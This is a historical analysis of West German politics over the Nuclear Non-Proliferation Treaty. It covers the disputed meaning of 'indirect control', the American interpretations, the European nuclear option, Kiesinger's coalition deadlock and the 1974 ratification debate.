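Article I forbids a nuclear-weapon state to transfer nuclear weapons, or "control over such weapons or explosive devices directly, or indirectly", to "any recipient whatsoever". Article II forbids a non-nuclear state to receive either. Handing over a warhead would clearly break both articles, but it is much less clear whether a state gains indirect control when it helps to choose targets, owns the missile that carries an ally's warhead, or has a veto over firing it.

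The German version translates "control" as *Verfügungsgewalt*, which suggests a real power to decide what is done with the weapon. That translation does not settle the meaning of "control", because only the Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish texts are authentic under the treaty.

Strauss raised the meaning of "indirect control" with Brandt on 2 July 1968, the day after the treaty opened for signature. He enclosed a note from unnamed "French friends", which the Wilson Center has published with his covering letter as *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Federal Minister of Foreign Affairs* (1968). According to the note, the Americans thought the term covered only arrangements that could lead a state to sovereign possession of nuclear weapons, while the Soviets wanted to ban anything that might lead there, however indirectly. The note warned that Moscow could then object to every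 alliance between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, push West Germany towards neutrality and interfere in civil research. It called the disagreement a deep-rooted misunderstanding and advised governments to demand a written Soviet definition before they signed.

Brandt replied on 25 July by forwarding a memorandum from Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's commissioner for disarmament. Both documents are in Brandt and Schnippenkötter's *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Franz J. Strauß* (1968). Schnippenkötter thought it was wrong to describe the superpowers' disagreement about "control" as a misunderstanding, as the French note had done. In his view, they knew they disagreed and had accepted it because they could reach a treaty on no other basis. His phrase for this is "completely aware disagreement" in the published translation and "a quite conscious dissent" in the Wilson Center's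 wording.

His memorandum explains how this came about. The American draft of March 1966 still included a definition of control, which was the ability to fire nuclear weapons without the agreement of an existing nuclear power. Under that definition, West Germany could have taken part in the planned NATO fleet as long as Washington kept a veto over firing. The Soviets objected that the fleet would give the Germans "access" to nuclear weapons, and this dispute stalled the negotiations.

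The two powers reached their compromise in secret talks in the autumn of 1966. Washington dropped its plan for the fleet, and the agreed articles banned indirect control without defining it. Bonn received the text on 16 December 1966. From then on, neither superpower would allow changes to the two articles, for fear of upsetting the compromise.

In 1967 Bonn asked Washington to put the old definition at least into its written explanations of the treaty. The Americans refused. They said that the treaty could serve its purpose without a definition, and that a new discussion would revive the quarrel over access and might lead the Soviets to question NATO arrangements they were tacitly tolerating. They told the Germans that ambiguity on this point was a virtue. They agreed only to explain the term orally at a secret meeting of the NATO Council, the alliance's governing body, on 20 April 1967.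 At that meeting they used a new and shorter definition, "the independent power to use nuclear weapons". The Soviet Union never accepted either version.

Schnippenkötter considered the broad Soviet reading legally as legitimate as the narrow American one. He even thought the history of the talks favoured it, since the Americans had indirectly acted as if the Soviets were right when they dropped the fleet. No court could settle the dispute, because the treaty contained no definition and named no arbitrator. He expected Moscow to apply the ban generously to countries whose intentions it considered peaceful and strictly to those it accused of aggression, and West Germany was the obvious target.

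He was not a neutral observer. The Wilson Center counts him among the officials who asked what a good treaty would look like while implying that nobody could get one, and the CSU's *Bayernkurier* printed his memorandum in full in February 1969. But he rejected the most alarming claims in Strauss's French note, which makes his account more credible. He wrote that Moscow did not object to every nuclear alliance and regarded NATO in its existing form as compatible with the treaty. His statement that the ambiguity was deliberate also fits the sequence of events, since the Americans had a definition, removed it and would not restore it in writing. His claim about the legal merits is more doubtful, because Washington may have abandoned the fleet to get a treaty without conceding that the Soviet definition was correct.

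### How much did the Soviet draft of 1967 prove?

Mertes also cited a memorandum on the mutual renunciation of force that the Soviet government sent to Kiesinger's government on 21 November 1967. It included a draft declaration in which West Germany would promise measures against militarism and Nazism, and renounce the acquisition and manufacture of nuclear weapons as well as access to them "in direkter oder indirekter Form" (in direct or indirect form). In a comment on the draft, the Soviet government offered to omit the nuclear passage if West Germany joined the NPT.

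Mertes concluded that the Soviets believed the NPT already banned every kind of access, whatever that might mean. The offer shows that Moscow regarded the treaty as an acceptable substitute for the declaration it wanted, but it does not prove that the two texts meant the same thing, since a government may settle for less than it first asks for. The Soviets had also tried and failed to get the word "access" into Articles I and II.

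Another of Mertes's quotations helped the other side. On 22 April 1968, shortly before the treaty opened for signature, the Soviet government's spokesman, Leonid Zamyatin, said that the questions discussed in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group did not, as far as anyone knew, concern the spread of nuclear weapons. There was therefore, he said, no direct breach. Mertes contrasted this with the allies' view that West German membership of the group was lawful, presumably because Zamyatin had ruled out only a "direct" breach. Yet Zamyatin was accepting that membership, which was the most important nuclear right West Germany actually had.

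Mertes was more convincing on why Soviet leaders pressed so hard for a West German signature. He explained that they knew the gaps in the promise of 1954 and feared that West Germany's allies might one day release it from that promise. They therefore wanted a treaty right of their own that would close every West German route to nuclear weapons, including the European option, the possibility that a future united Europe that included West Germany might have nuclear weapons. This account was reasonable, but because the gaps were real, it also gave other countries a reason to value the treaty.

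### What the six American interpretations covered

Supporters of ratification relied on six American statements about what the treaty permitted. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, repeated them to a Senate committee on 10 July 1968, and the government reprinted his words in its bill to the Bundestag. He ran them together as continuous prose. Divided in the way that the speakers of 1974 cited them, they are:

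1. The treaty deals only with what it prohibits, not with what it permits.
2. The "nuclear weapons" that nobody may transfer are bombs and warheads.
3. The treaty does not prohibit the transfer of delivery systems, or control over them, as long as no bombs or warheads are included.
4. It does not prohibit allies from consulting and planning together on nuclear defence, as long as no transfer of weapons or control results.
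5. It does not prohibit the stationing of nuclear weapons on allied territory, because this involves no transfer of weapons or control "unless and until" the allies decide to go to war, when the treaty would no longer govern.
6. It does not deal with European unity, and would not stop a new federated European state from succeeding to the nuclear status of one of its former members.

The third, fourth and fifth statements protected almost everything West Germany was already doing in NATO: owning launchers, sitting in the Nuclear Planning Group and hosting American warheads. The fifth also implied that West German crews could receive warheads once war had begun, although no article of the treaty makes an exception for war.

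Birrenbach's report explains why the statements carried weight. The United States had presented them to the NATO Council on 20 April 1967 in a form that the committee considered binding towards its allies under international law. On 28 April American diplomats presented them to the Soviet delegation in Geneva, which knew how much they mattered to NATO and accepted them without objection. The Soviet Union also raised no objection while it was ratifying the treaty. Rusk and a senior US defence department official had also made the statements part of the record on which the Senate judged the treaty.

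The government claimed a high legal rank for these interpretations, as an instrument related to the treaty under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An instrument made by some of the parties has that rank only if the others accept it as related to the treaty. Birrenbach therefore claimed the rank "at any rate" between the United States and its European partners. Against the Soviet Union he relied mainly on its silence, which was a respectable argument but did not amount to Soviet consent. A government that hears an interpretation, knows its importance and then ratifies without comment is in a poor position to complain later.

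Mertes admitted that the statements were important and that Moscow had not contradicted them, but he replied, correctly, that they still did not define control. The statements approved certain arrangements and left all others to the wording of the two articles. Bangemann doubted that any text could satisfy Mertes, because language cannot rule out every rival interpretation. That answer was too easy, since the Americans had produced a workable one-sentence definition in 1966 and left it out of the treaty because the Soviets would not have signed it.

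The two Christian Democrats disagreed less than their votes suggest. According to Birrenbach's report, all the CDU/CSU members of the committee agreed that the treaty gave the Soviet Union no legal means of interfering in European unification and did not conflict with NATO's existing nuclear arrangements. Birrenbach concluded that if Moscow claimed otherwise, it would be using the treaty as a pretext, and the problem would be political rather than legal.

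Mertes feared this political use because he thought a treaty text could make Soviet pressure look lawful and so influence opinion in West Germany. He said that some German politicians had not opposed the Soviet interpretation at all in the disputes of 1973. The government pointed to the withdrawal clause in Article X and to *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine that Adenauer had once applied to the promise of 1954. Mertes accepted the reference but was uneasy about it. He said that because Germany had broken treaties in the Nazi years, a democratic Germany had to treat keeping agreements as a pillar of its foreign policy.

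### Two European cases

The ambiguity could have mattered most for the European option. If France, West Germany and their neighbours formed a federation whose central government ran defence and all foreign policy that bore on external security, the French warheads would belong to the new state, even if the central government did not take over every other task of government.

On the American reading, the treaty would allow a federation that included France and West Germany to succeed to France's nuclear status. Bangemann explained that a transfer requires two separate states, one that gives and one that receives. The federation would instead replace its member states, which would no longer have separate defence policies. The number of governments able to start a nuclear war would not increase. If Britain also joined, the number in western Europe would fall from two to one, which would fit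 the treaty's purpose.

This reasoning has a gap, because the federation would inherit both France's status as a nuclear power and West Germany's promise to remain without nuclear weapons, and the treaty has no rule on which should prevail. The committee heard the argument that if states cannot shed their duties by merging, they cannot lose their rights by merging either, but this shows only that both the rights and the duties survive. The better argument is that the treaty aims to prevent new centres of decision, and such a federation would create none. Bangemann added that several members of the European Community had already ratified, so any legal obstacle to a nuclear federation existed whether or not West Germany ratified.

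If Paris and Bonn created a joint force without a common government, each would keep its own foreign policy, and both would have to agree before the force could fire. A German veto alone would not amount to control under either American definition, since Bonn could not use the weapons independently. But Rusk had also said that the treaty forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons (including ownership of them) or of control over them to any recipient, "including a multilateral entity". A joint force that owned the warheads or could decide on their use would be such a recipient. On the American reading, the treaty would permit the arrangement only if France kept the warheads and the decision to use them.

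The opponents were right about this second case. Schnippenkötter, too, had written that even the Americans thought the treaty ruled out a nuclear European defence community, and that the Soviets would probably object to other intermediate stages. Birrenbach's report covers the problem only briefly. According to the report, the government was not considering any cooperation beyond what the American statements covered, and some committee members added that the possible partners could not take part anyway because they were parties to the treaty themselves. This last argument did not apply to France, the most important possible partner, which was not a party in 1974.

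The final Article II is less strict than the clause in the 1965 draft that Strauss called the treaty's real catch. It forbids West Germany to make nuclear weapons or seek help in making them, but it does not expressly ban helping France to make weapons that remain entirely French. Bonn could arguably have contributed money, but it could not have acquired a share in the weapons in return, and Strauss wanted West Germany to get a say in exchange for contributing.

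| Arrangement | American reading | Soviet position, as Bonn understood it |
|---|---|---|
| American warheads in West Germany, in American custody | Lawful | Tolerated without formal approval |
| West German seat in the Nuclear Planning Group | Lawful | No "direct" breach, according to Zamyatin in 1968 |
| European federation that inherits French warheads | Lawful if it controls its own external security | Opposed, according to Mertes |
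| Franco-German force that owns warheads, without a common government | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Birrenbach and Mertes disagreed about how much this loss mattered. Birrenbach observed that a Europe able to use the option was even more distant in 1974 than it had seemed at the bill's first reading a few months earlier. Mertes answered that he wanted to keep the possibility open however unlikely it was, including the stages that might lead to a full union. He also feared that the treaty would draw a security border through western Europe, with Britain and France on one side and their neighbours on the other. That border already existed, because Britain and France had nuclear weapons and the others did not. But the treaty made it harder to cross gradually, and a European federation was unlikely to form in one step.

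### Did Moscow use the treaty as Mertes feared?

During the Cold War, Moscow made very little use of Articles I and II to oppose NATO's nuclear arrangements in West Germany. When American medium-range missiles arrived there in 1983, it relied chiefly on threats of counter-deployment and on the Western peace movement. West Germany kept its seat in the Nuclear Planning Group and its part in NATO's nuclear sharing, under which allied aircraft would carry American bombs in a war.

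In the Two Plus Four Treaty of 1990, which opened the way to German unification, both German states reaffirmed that they renounced the manufacture, possession and control of nuclear weapons. This was the kind of direct promise to Moscow that Mertes had not wanted to give without a concession in return, and this time the Soviet Union agreed to unification in the same treaty. Ratifying the NPT had not destroyed the chance of a bargain over Germany, although the bargain resulted far more from the collapse of Soviet power in eastern Europe than from anything Bonn could offer on nuclear weapons.

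The fear that Moscow would change its interpretation eventually came true. From the mid-2010s Russian diplomats argued at NPT meetings that nuclear sharing violated Articles I and II, because airmen from non-nuclear states were training to use American bombs. Mertes had foreseen that Moscow might return to its old reading, and Moscow's silence in 1967 did not prevent this. But the accusation had little practical effect. The American bombs stayed in Germany, and in 2022 Berlin decided to buy new American aircraft to carry them.

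Russia then weakened its own case in March 2023, when President Putin announced that he would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. He said that the United States had long done the same with its allies, and that Russia would not break its non-proliferation obligations because it would not hand over control. This argument was close to the fifth American interpretation. The undefined word gave Moscow room to change its position, as Schnippenkötter had predicted, but in Belarus the narrow meaning suited Russian policy.

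The European option returned to politics in 2025, when doubts about American protection grew. In March President Macron opened a debate on whether the French deterrent could protect other European countries, but insisted that the decision to use it would remain with the French president. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor that May, wanted talks with France and Britain on nuclear protection to supplement the American guarantee. In February 2026 he said that he had begun confidential talks with Macron and that Germany would keep to its legal obligations.

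Under the American interpretations of the treaty, French and German officials may do joint nuclear planning, and France could station aircraft or even warheads in Germany if it kept control of the weapons. A jointly owned nuclear force without a common government remains unlawful, and France, which joined the NPT in 1992, now has its own duty under Article I not to create one. The treaty has therefore ruled out the option Strauss wanted to keep open, though no French president has offered to share the decision to use France's nuclear weapons.

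## Why could Kiesinger's government not decide?

Kurt Georg Kiesinger governed with the CSU, which rejected the treaty, and the SPD, which increasingly wanted to sign it. He had the constitutional power to sign without the CSU's agreement. He could also have refused to sign and waited to see whether the SPD would leave the coalition. He did neither in almost three years, and the question was still open when the election of September 1969 ended his coalition.

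### Where the parties and officials stood

The CSU opposed the treaty outright, a position Küntzel labels "Fundamentalopposition". Strauss had told the chancellor in February 1967 that he would not consent to joining, and because he objected to the whole idea, no improvement to the text could win him over. According to the Wilson Center, he told CSU colleagues in September 1968 that it had been a "big mistake" to "allow" Brandt and the Foreign Office to negotiate over details, because this obscured the treaty's central faults.

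Küntzel describes the CDU, by contrast, as undecided and torn. Some of its politicians worried about industry, others about Europe or reunification, and many might have accepted a treaty with a time limit or firmer guarantees. This made it hard to say how much the treaty had to improve to satisfy the party. In February 1969 Gerhard Schröder, the CDU defence minister, told his American counterpart, Melvin Laird, that national German control or production of nuclear weapons was not an issue, whether or not Bonn signed.

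The SPD's leaders moved slowly towards signing the treaty. Georg Duckwitz, state secretary in the Foreign Office, argued for it in early July 1968, and Brandt took up his arguments within days. The party's members of parliament still had doubts the following spring, when an SPD working group on non-proliferation sent the Foreign Office a list of questions. According to *Aufzeichnung des Ministerialdirektors Ruete* (Ruete, 1969), a ministry memorandum, one question was whether inspections could work without harming industry or adding to its costs.

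Brandt also had opponents inside his own ministry. Schnippenkötter and Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, wanted to keep West Germany out of the treaty by holding out for a "good" one, whereas Strauss refused outright. Their critics in Bonn, who called themselves "pragmatists and realists", called the two men "fundamentalists".

This method suited civil servants because asking for a better text looked like part of their job, whereas rejecting a policy their minister favoured would have been defiance. They could also follow each concession with another request. Both ambassadors also argued their case in public, which many people took as contradicting Brandt. After one such occasion in February 1967, Helmut Schmidt, who led the SPD in the Bundestag, let it be known that as foreign minister he would have dismissed Grewe. Brandt did not dismiss him, and in September 1968 both ambassadors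 were still advising the government on whether to sign.

The American diplomat's remark of November 1967 that nobody at the top in Bonn supported the NPT was one foreigner's impression, formed before the superpowers had agreed on an inspection article. But it is consistent with the differences between the parties if "support" means liking the treaty. Even Brandt wanted to sign mainly because he thought staying out would do more harm. The coalition was therefore arguing mainly about how much harm a refusal would do, and its experts disagreed about that as widely as its politicians.

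### "Atomic complicity"

Kiesinger made his own dislike of the treaty public early, complaining to journalists at the end of February 1967 of an "atomic complicity" between the United States and the Soviet Union. The phrase was milder than anything Strauss was saying, but it was remarkable from a chancellor whose country relied on American protection.

West Germany had a real grievance about consultation. Until the autumn of 1966 Washington had consulted Bonn closely about the treaty, and in 1965 American officials had even discouraged Britain from presenting a draft that would have outlawed the planned NATO nuclear fleet. On 18 October 1966, however, Dean Rusk decided to show the Soviets new language that ruled out the fleet before he showed it to the Germans or the other allies. He saw no use in upsetting the allies until he was sure that Moscow was serious, and he reasoned that they would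 still be consulted on any wording. He did let the American ambassador to NATO announce that the United States would not transfer nuclear weapons to non-nuclear countries or give up control of the weapons, which he thought should warn the Germans where the talks were heading.

Kiesinger's complaint was fair for the autumn of 1966, but by the time he made it the Americans had been consulting Bonn almost weekly for two months. On 22 February Ambassador McGhee called on Kiesinger and left him a copy of the draft preamble and the proposed American interpretations. Kiesinger's account to the press also contradicted that of his foreign minister, Brandt, who had told German journalists on 28 January that Washington had kept the government adequately informed.

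The complaint did not commit him to rejecting the treaty. His government spent the next sixteen months trying to change the text, which gave the coalition a common task and let it put off deciding whether to sign. This ended when the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

### Brandt's letter of 15 July 1968

Two weeks later, following up a conversation, Brandt sent Kiesinger a written case for signing in all three capitals by early autumn. He conceded that a West German signature might not count for much, but he thought that every week of unforced hesitation did damage that even a later signature could not undo. Bonn had never received credit for its renunciation of 1954, he wrote, and it was not receiving any for its careful study of the NPT. He blamed this partly on contradictory statements by coalition politicians, some of them members of the government.

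Brandt argued against waiting. The Americans had by now published their interpretations, and Bonn could quickly clear up any remaining questions. Some colleagues wanted to wait for a conference of non-nuclear states due to open in Geneva in late August, but he expected most participants to have signed by then and thought West Germany would have an easier time there if it had signed too. Other states able to build nuclear weapons might share some German concerns, but none would defend Bonn. "We are remaining alone", he wrote. Bonn could not justify waiting by pointing to France either, because France had told its European allies on 8 July that it would behave towards other countries as if it had signed.

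Euratom was a better reason for delay, but Brandt thought it applied only to ratification, which had to wait for the verification agreement anyway. The European Commission asked only that member states declare a reservation when they signed. Brandt therefore proposed to sign at once, examine the treaty calmly during the ratification process and complete ratification after the 1969 election. This would in effect have let the coalition postpone the final decision while removing most of the pressure from abroad.

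Brandt did not discuss a weakness in the proposal. Withdrawing after signing would have been far more embarrassing than never signing, because it would have looked like a change of mind about nuclear weapons. Strauss and his allies therefore had good reason to treat the signature as the real decision.

Some people wanted to wait for the American presidential election in November 1968 before deciding, and others wanted to wait even longer. Brandt also warned Kiesinger that if the question dragged on into the West German election campaign, it "might break up the Grand Coalition" while the coalition still had important work to do. He expected that if the governing parties signed then, nationalists would accuse them of betraying the country and Eastern governments would claim the signature as their own victory. Brandt therefore wanted to settle the dispute early, but Kiesinger came to believe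 that putting off the decision would protect the coalition.

### The invasion of Czechoslovakia

On the night of 20 August 1968 Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Brandt's timetable collapsed. The invasion made a gesture of détente towards Moscow look foolish. The Australian *Cablegram from Embassy in Bonn to Department of External Affairs* (1968), sent on 29 August, reported that West Germans "from the Chancellor down" were voicing fears about their vulnerability. They considered it vital that the treaty should not impair Euratom, hinder civil nuclear energy or prevent a united Europe from possessing nuclear weapons.

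The invasion also strengthened an argument against signing the treaty, because it made the Soviet Union's claim to a right to intervene in West Germany harder to dismiss. The Soviet government based this claim on Articles 53 and 107 of the United Nations Charter, which contain exceptions for measures against the enemy states of the Second World War. Opponents of signature pointed out that the NPT's preamble refers to the Charter without reservation. Brandt had replied in July that making this a reason not to sign would revive obsolete clauses and show enormous distrust of the United States.

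Brandt still spoke at the Geneva conference on 3 September. According to the Willy Brandt Biography's *Speech at the Conference of non-nuclear nations in Geneva, 3 September 1968*, he stressed that West Germany refused to make or own nuclear weapons and sought no power over those stored on its soil. He did not announce that it would sign the treaty.

Kiesinger now asked the Foreign Office to assess the political consequences of a "hypothetical" decision not to sign. On 30 August Hans Ruete, who headed the responsible department, passed the question to Grewe, to Schnippenkötter in Geneva and to Helmut Allardt, the ambassador in Moscow. He later asked Otto Hauber, an official in the disarmament section in Bonn, for a separate assessment.

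### Four forecasts of the cost

In a secret telegram of 5 September, *Consequences of a potential German non-signing of the NP Treaty* (Grewe, 1968), Grewe argued that NATO and the treaty were incompatible in the long run. He thought the treaty would undermine NATO politically and morally, and eventually its military deterrent as well, because the Americans had negotiated it with the potential enemy and the Soviets openly described it as aimed at Germany. In his view, the alliance would benefit if the treaty failed.

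The ambassador admitted that Bonn would face a "severe stress test" if the treaty failed because West Germany had not signed. But he thought the country could withstand this if it chose the right moment and argued well, and he saw such a moment in the disillusionment over Prague. If the treaty came into force anyway, he expected years of pressure to sign. Bonn could reconsider if resisting became too damaging. He saw no compelling reason to sign soon and hoped that a Republican would win the White House. He also hoped that Republican senators would not limit their candidate's options by approving the treaty first. His remark that "maybe one can also contribute towards it" suggested that Bonn might quietly help delay the treaty in the Senate.

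Schnippenkötter (1968), in *Report No. 597 from Swidbert Schnippenkötter, Geneva*, thought that refusing to join the treaty and leaving the question undecided would both do little objective harm, but that an open refusal would damage the atmosphere more. He expected the Soviets to still negotiate with Washington on nuclear arms and to step up their propaganda against Bonn, without being able to harm Berlin or West German security. He expected no significant reaction in the United States beyond some irritation among Democrats, and the strongest feelings in the Benelux countries, Scandinavia and Canada.

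This forecast assumed that Bonn would keep its non-nuclear status credible, for example by repeating the promise of 1954 and accepting a Euratom verification agreement even without signing the NPT, and that it would avoid the blame if the treaty failed. Schnippenkötter acknowledged that the consequences would be worse if West Germany were holding up a treaty that everyone else accepted, but he declined to examine that case because he considered such a policy unrealistic. He advised the government to keep the question open, talk only about the issues that still needed work and never name a date, since it would have to excuse itself each time it missed one. As evidence that this could succeed, he cited the good reception of Brandt's Geneva speech, which had not promised a signature.

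Allardt looked for a middle course. The Wilson Center reports that on 7 September he recommended signing in London and Washington under certain conditions, and in Moscow only once Soviet behaviour had made this possible. The treaty requires a signature in only one capital, so withholding one in Moscow would have shown displeasure without keeping West Germany out. Allardt's plan therefore implied that staying out was the worse choice. But it would have pleased few people in the coalition, because Strauss objected to the treaty wherever Bonn signed it and Brandt wanted to use the signature to improve relations with the East.

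In his *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor* (16 September 1968), Hauber began with the case that Schnippenkötter had declined to examine. He assumed that the treaty would come into force and that almost all of NATO, the other non-nuclear Euratom members, Japan and Sweden would join. He also refused to distinguish between an announced refusal and an indefinite delay. Foreigners would accept talk of unresolved issues for a while, he wrote, but would see such talk as a pretext once the Czechoslovak crisis had calmed down and countries such as Italy, Switzerland and Japan had decided to join.

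Hauber expected that if West Germany stayed out of the treaty, it would isolate itself in NATO and strengthen those allies who valued the alliance as a way of restraining Germany. It would gain no nuclear freedom, because the 1954 ban on production would remain and the allies would enforce it more strictly. Nor would staying out preserve the European option, since the other states needed for a united Europe would be bound by the treaty. Moscow would increase its pressure and might try to revive the four victorious powers' joint authority over Germany, while East Germany would gain standing abroad. American suppliers might withhold nuclear fuel even if Bonn accepted inspections. Like Grewe, Hauber predicted years of pressure if the treaty came into force, but he concluded that West Germany probably could not resist it without unacceptable harm.

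Hauber was right about American policy. Richard Nixon, a Republican, won the presidency and went ahead with the treaty, and the Senate approved it on 13 March 1969 by 83 votes to 15. But Nixon also told his officials not to press other countries to follow, especially West Germany, and in April Ruete found the new administration generally more understanding towards Bonn on the treaty. Schnippenkötter's forecast was the better one for a single year of delay, but that is little evidence of what a permanent refusal would have brought. Hauber had expected the decisions of three other countries to expose the excuse. Italy signed in January 1969, Switzerland that November and Japan in February 1970, so Bonn never had to stand alone for long.

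Because the experts disagreed, they also could not make the decision for Kiesinger. Hauber told Ruete that he could not reconcile his own political judgement and those of the three ambassadors. Ruete sent Brandt both his department's paper and Schnippenkötter's to prepare him for a meeting with the chancellor.

### What the seats allowed

The election of September 1965 had given the CDU 196 of the 496 seats in the Bundestag, the CSU 49, the SPD 202 and the FDP 49. This total excludes the 22 deputies from West Berlin, who had no full vote. A candidate needed 249 votes to become chancellor, whether at the start of a term or as a mid-term replacement.

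| Combination | Seats |
|---|---|
| CDU, CSU and SPD (the Grand Coalition) | 447 |
| CDU and SPD without the CSU | 398 |
| CDU, CSU and FDP | 294 |
| SPD and FDP | 251 |
| CDU and CSU | 245 |
| CDU and FDP | 245 |

In the Bundestag, the coalition could have lost every CSU vote and still had 149 more than it needed. The CSU also had too few votes to block a decision in the cabinet, where it had three ministers, the SPD had nine, and the CDU had seven and the chancellor. Under the government's rules of procedure, a majority of the cabinet decides, and the chancellor's vote breaks a tie. If Kiesinger had voted with the SPD ministers to sign the treaty, he would have won even if every other CDU minister had sided with Strauss and the CSU.

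Kiesinger would also have risked his own position, because Strauss was threatening to end the CSU's joint Bundestag group with the CDU. The source for the threat is a handwritten note of 16 September 1968 by Karl Theodor zu Guttenberg, a CSU politician and Kiesinger's parliamentary state secretary in the chancellery. Given Guttenberg's job, Kiesinger probably knew of the threat.

Kiesinger's claim to lead the government rested on the CDU and CSU together being the largest group in the Bundestag. Without the CSU, the CDU would have had six fewer seats than the SPD. The CDU and FDP together were four votes short of a majority, so if the CSU had left, the CDU could have governed only with the SPD. Kiesinger would then have remained chancellor only as long as the SPD preferred him to Brandt.

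A split would also have hurt the CDU at the polls. The CSU could have run candidates nationwide in 1969 and competed with the CDU for conservative voters, just as the far-right NPD was hoping to enter the Bundestag. Each party would have had to build an organisation in the other's territory within a year. The coalition's large majority did not protect the CDU from these consequences, so the CSU could block a cabinet decision even though it held only a tenth of the seats.

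It is less certain that Strauss would have carried out the threat. In late 1976 he persuaded the CSU's deputies to end their joint parliamentary group with the CDU so that the party could compete across West Germany. When the CDU indicated that it could run in Bavaria, the CSU backed down. Kiesinger could have responded the same way in 1968, and the CSU would then have risked its dominance in Bavaria over a treaty that had failed to rouse the public. But Kiesinger disliked the treaty, and testing whether Strauss was serious would have put the CDU's election campaign at risk.

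The SPD could also have ended the deadlock by joining with the FDP. Together they had 251 seats, two more than they needed to replace Kiesinger with Brandt, whose cabinet could then have signed. The same majority could later have passed the consent law even if every CDU and CSU member voted against it. It could not have forced Kiesinger to sign while he remained in office, because a Bundestag resolution on foreign policy does not bind the cabinet.

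A majority of two made a change of government risky, because members elect the chancellor by secret ballot and three defectors would have been enough to defeat Brandt. The SPD's leaders had considered an alliance with the FDP in November 1966 but chose the CDU/CSU, partly because they did not trust such a small margin. The FDP then moved closer to the SPD under Walter Scheel, its chairman from January 1968, and in March 1969 the two parties together elected the Social Democrat Gustav Heinemann as Federal President. When Brandt formed a government with the FDP after the 1969 election, the two parties had 254 seats, only three more than in the old Bundestag, but they had become more willing to rely on a small majority.

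Brandt did not threaten to leave the government over the treaty. In his July letter he treated the end of the coalition as a danger to avoid, whereas Strauss was willing to talk about causing it. This gave the CSU an advantage over the SPD, which had four times as many seats, because Kiesinger had more reason to fear Strauss's reaction to a signature than Brandt's to another delay.

### Waiting for the election

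Over the following year Kiesinger's government largely did what Schnippenkötter had recommended. It neither refused to join the treaty nor set a date for joining, and its diplomats worked on the remaining issues. In early 1969 it wanted the Soviet government to disclaim any special right of intervention by assuring Bonn that signing would have the same effects for West Germany as for other non-nuclear states.

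New problems kept adding to the old ones. In a secret memorandum of 13 November 1967, the Americans had promised to take account of the negotiations between Euratom and the IAEA before they ratified the NPT. In March 1969 the State Department told the West German embassy that it had made this promise on the assumption that the negotiations would already be under way, and that the promise had no effect until they began. Ruete noted that nobody had mentioned this condition in the original talks. He advised against releasing the Americans from the promise, but he did not want to irritate Nixon's government by insisting that it be kept in full. He proposed instead asking Washington to press the slower Euratom members, above all the Netherlands, to speed up work on an agreement.

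This technical matter was also a domestic one, because the Foreign Office had cited the American promise when it answered questions about the treaty from the SPD and CDU/CSU groups. Those answers were now out of date. State Secretary Günther Harkort signed the instructions to Washington but sent the file to Brandt first, with a handwritten note that the American change of plan could cause trouble at home. Critics could now cite a broken American assurance as another reason to wait.

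Delay also made it harder for Bonn to win trust in the East. In April 1969 the Polish deputy foreign minister, Józef Winiewicz, told a West German diplomat that signing the treaty could strengthen trust in Bonn's intentions, and that people in Poland could not understand why there were reasons against it. He also complained that Bonn did not present a single position. By then the treaty was part of a larger quarrel over policy towards the East. The Warsaw Pact was promoting a European security conference that month. Brandt said the idea was worth discussing, while Kiesinger warned a CDU rally that it amounted to a Soviet demand to accept the division of Europe.

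The quarrel over the treaty grew more bitter in the coalition's last year, though the two sides largely repeated themselves. The Wilson Center attributes the coalition's survival to Kiesinger's willingness to postpone the decision and to the approaching end of the parliamentary term. A general election was due in September 1969, so each party could hope to emerge from it in a better position, and neither had much to gain by bringing down the government a few months early. Brandt had feared that the election would instead break up the coalition over the treaty.

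### Opponent or coalition manager?

The National Security Archive writes that Kiesinger "never approved the treaty", and there is a good case that he opposed it. He publicly attacked it within three months of taking office. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, he asked his diplomats what would happen if West Germany did not sign, and Schnippenkötter observed that this question left out the advantages and disadvantages of joining. Kiesinger also had the votes in cabinet and parliament to overrule Strauss but never tried to.

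Another reading is that he was mainly trying to keep his government together. He let Brandt's ministry negotiate for improvements, although Strauss considered this a mistake. In September 1968, Grewe told Bonn that the shock of the invasion of Czechoslovakia made it a favourable moment to resist. This would have been a convinced opponent's best opportunity, but Kiesinger did not take it, probably because an outright refusal could have driven the SPD towards the FDP. His question about the disadvantages of not signing also fits this reading, since he may only have wanted to know how long he could wait.

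The second reading explains more of what he did, because opposition to the treaty alone cannot explain why he did not reject it. But he did not have to be completely passive to keep the coalition together. A chancellor who wanted to sign could have told both partners which assurances would satisfy him and tried to win over the undecided part of the CDU. Strauss would then have had to split the group over a smaller disagreement. There is little sign that Kiesinger tried this. He disliked the treaty enough to accept delay, and he did not reject it because he needed the SPD. Strauss's threat made signing politically harder, but Kiesinger had shown no wish to sign before Strauss made it.

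## How did the treaty pass the Bundestag in 1974?

The ratification bill had a safe majority from the start. The SPD and FDP had won 271 of the 496 seats with full voting rights in November 1972, and both parties wanted the treaty. The CDU/CSU group held the other 225 seats and had no common position. Its chairman, Karl Carstens, favoured ratification, while Strauss had written to the members advising against it.

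### From the states to the committee

The Bundesrat's opinion of 6 July 1973 caused the government little trouble, because the states raised doubts about industry and the verification agreement but did not reject the treaty. Brandt sent the bill to the Bundestag on 10 September. One of its three articles extended the law to West Berlin without affecting the Allied powers' rights there, including those over demilitarisation.

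The Bundestag handled the treaty bill together with a separate bill on the verification agreement. At the first reading, in its 64th sitting in the autumn of 1973, Birrenbach set out the doubts of the CDU/CSU group. The bills then went to the foreign affairs committee, which spent two full days on them, mainly discussing the European option and whether the treaty would give Moscow a new hold over western Europe. The committee appointed four rapporteurs: Birrenbach and Mertes for the CDU/CSU, Alfons Pawelczyk for the SPD and Martin Bangemann for the FDP. The two Christian Democrats disagreed about the treaty, and their colleagues on the committee were also divided, with eight of the fifteen CDU/CSU members opposing ratification.

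The verification agreement caused no division. According to Birrenbach's account in the Bundestag's stenographic record, the committee examined it closely and found little to object to. Governments could turn down individual inspectors. France stayed outside the inspections, apart from those on American uranium, but had promised its European partners that it would not exploit this commercially. The Soviet Union accepted no inspections, but it had not yet competed with German firms for reactor orders. The only question the committee left open was who would pay for expensive monitoring instruments. The government promised to keep the burden on power stations and other plants as low as possible.

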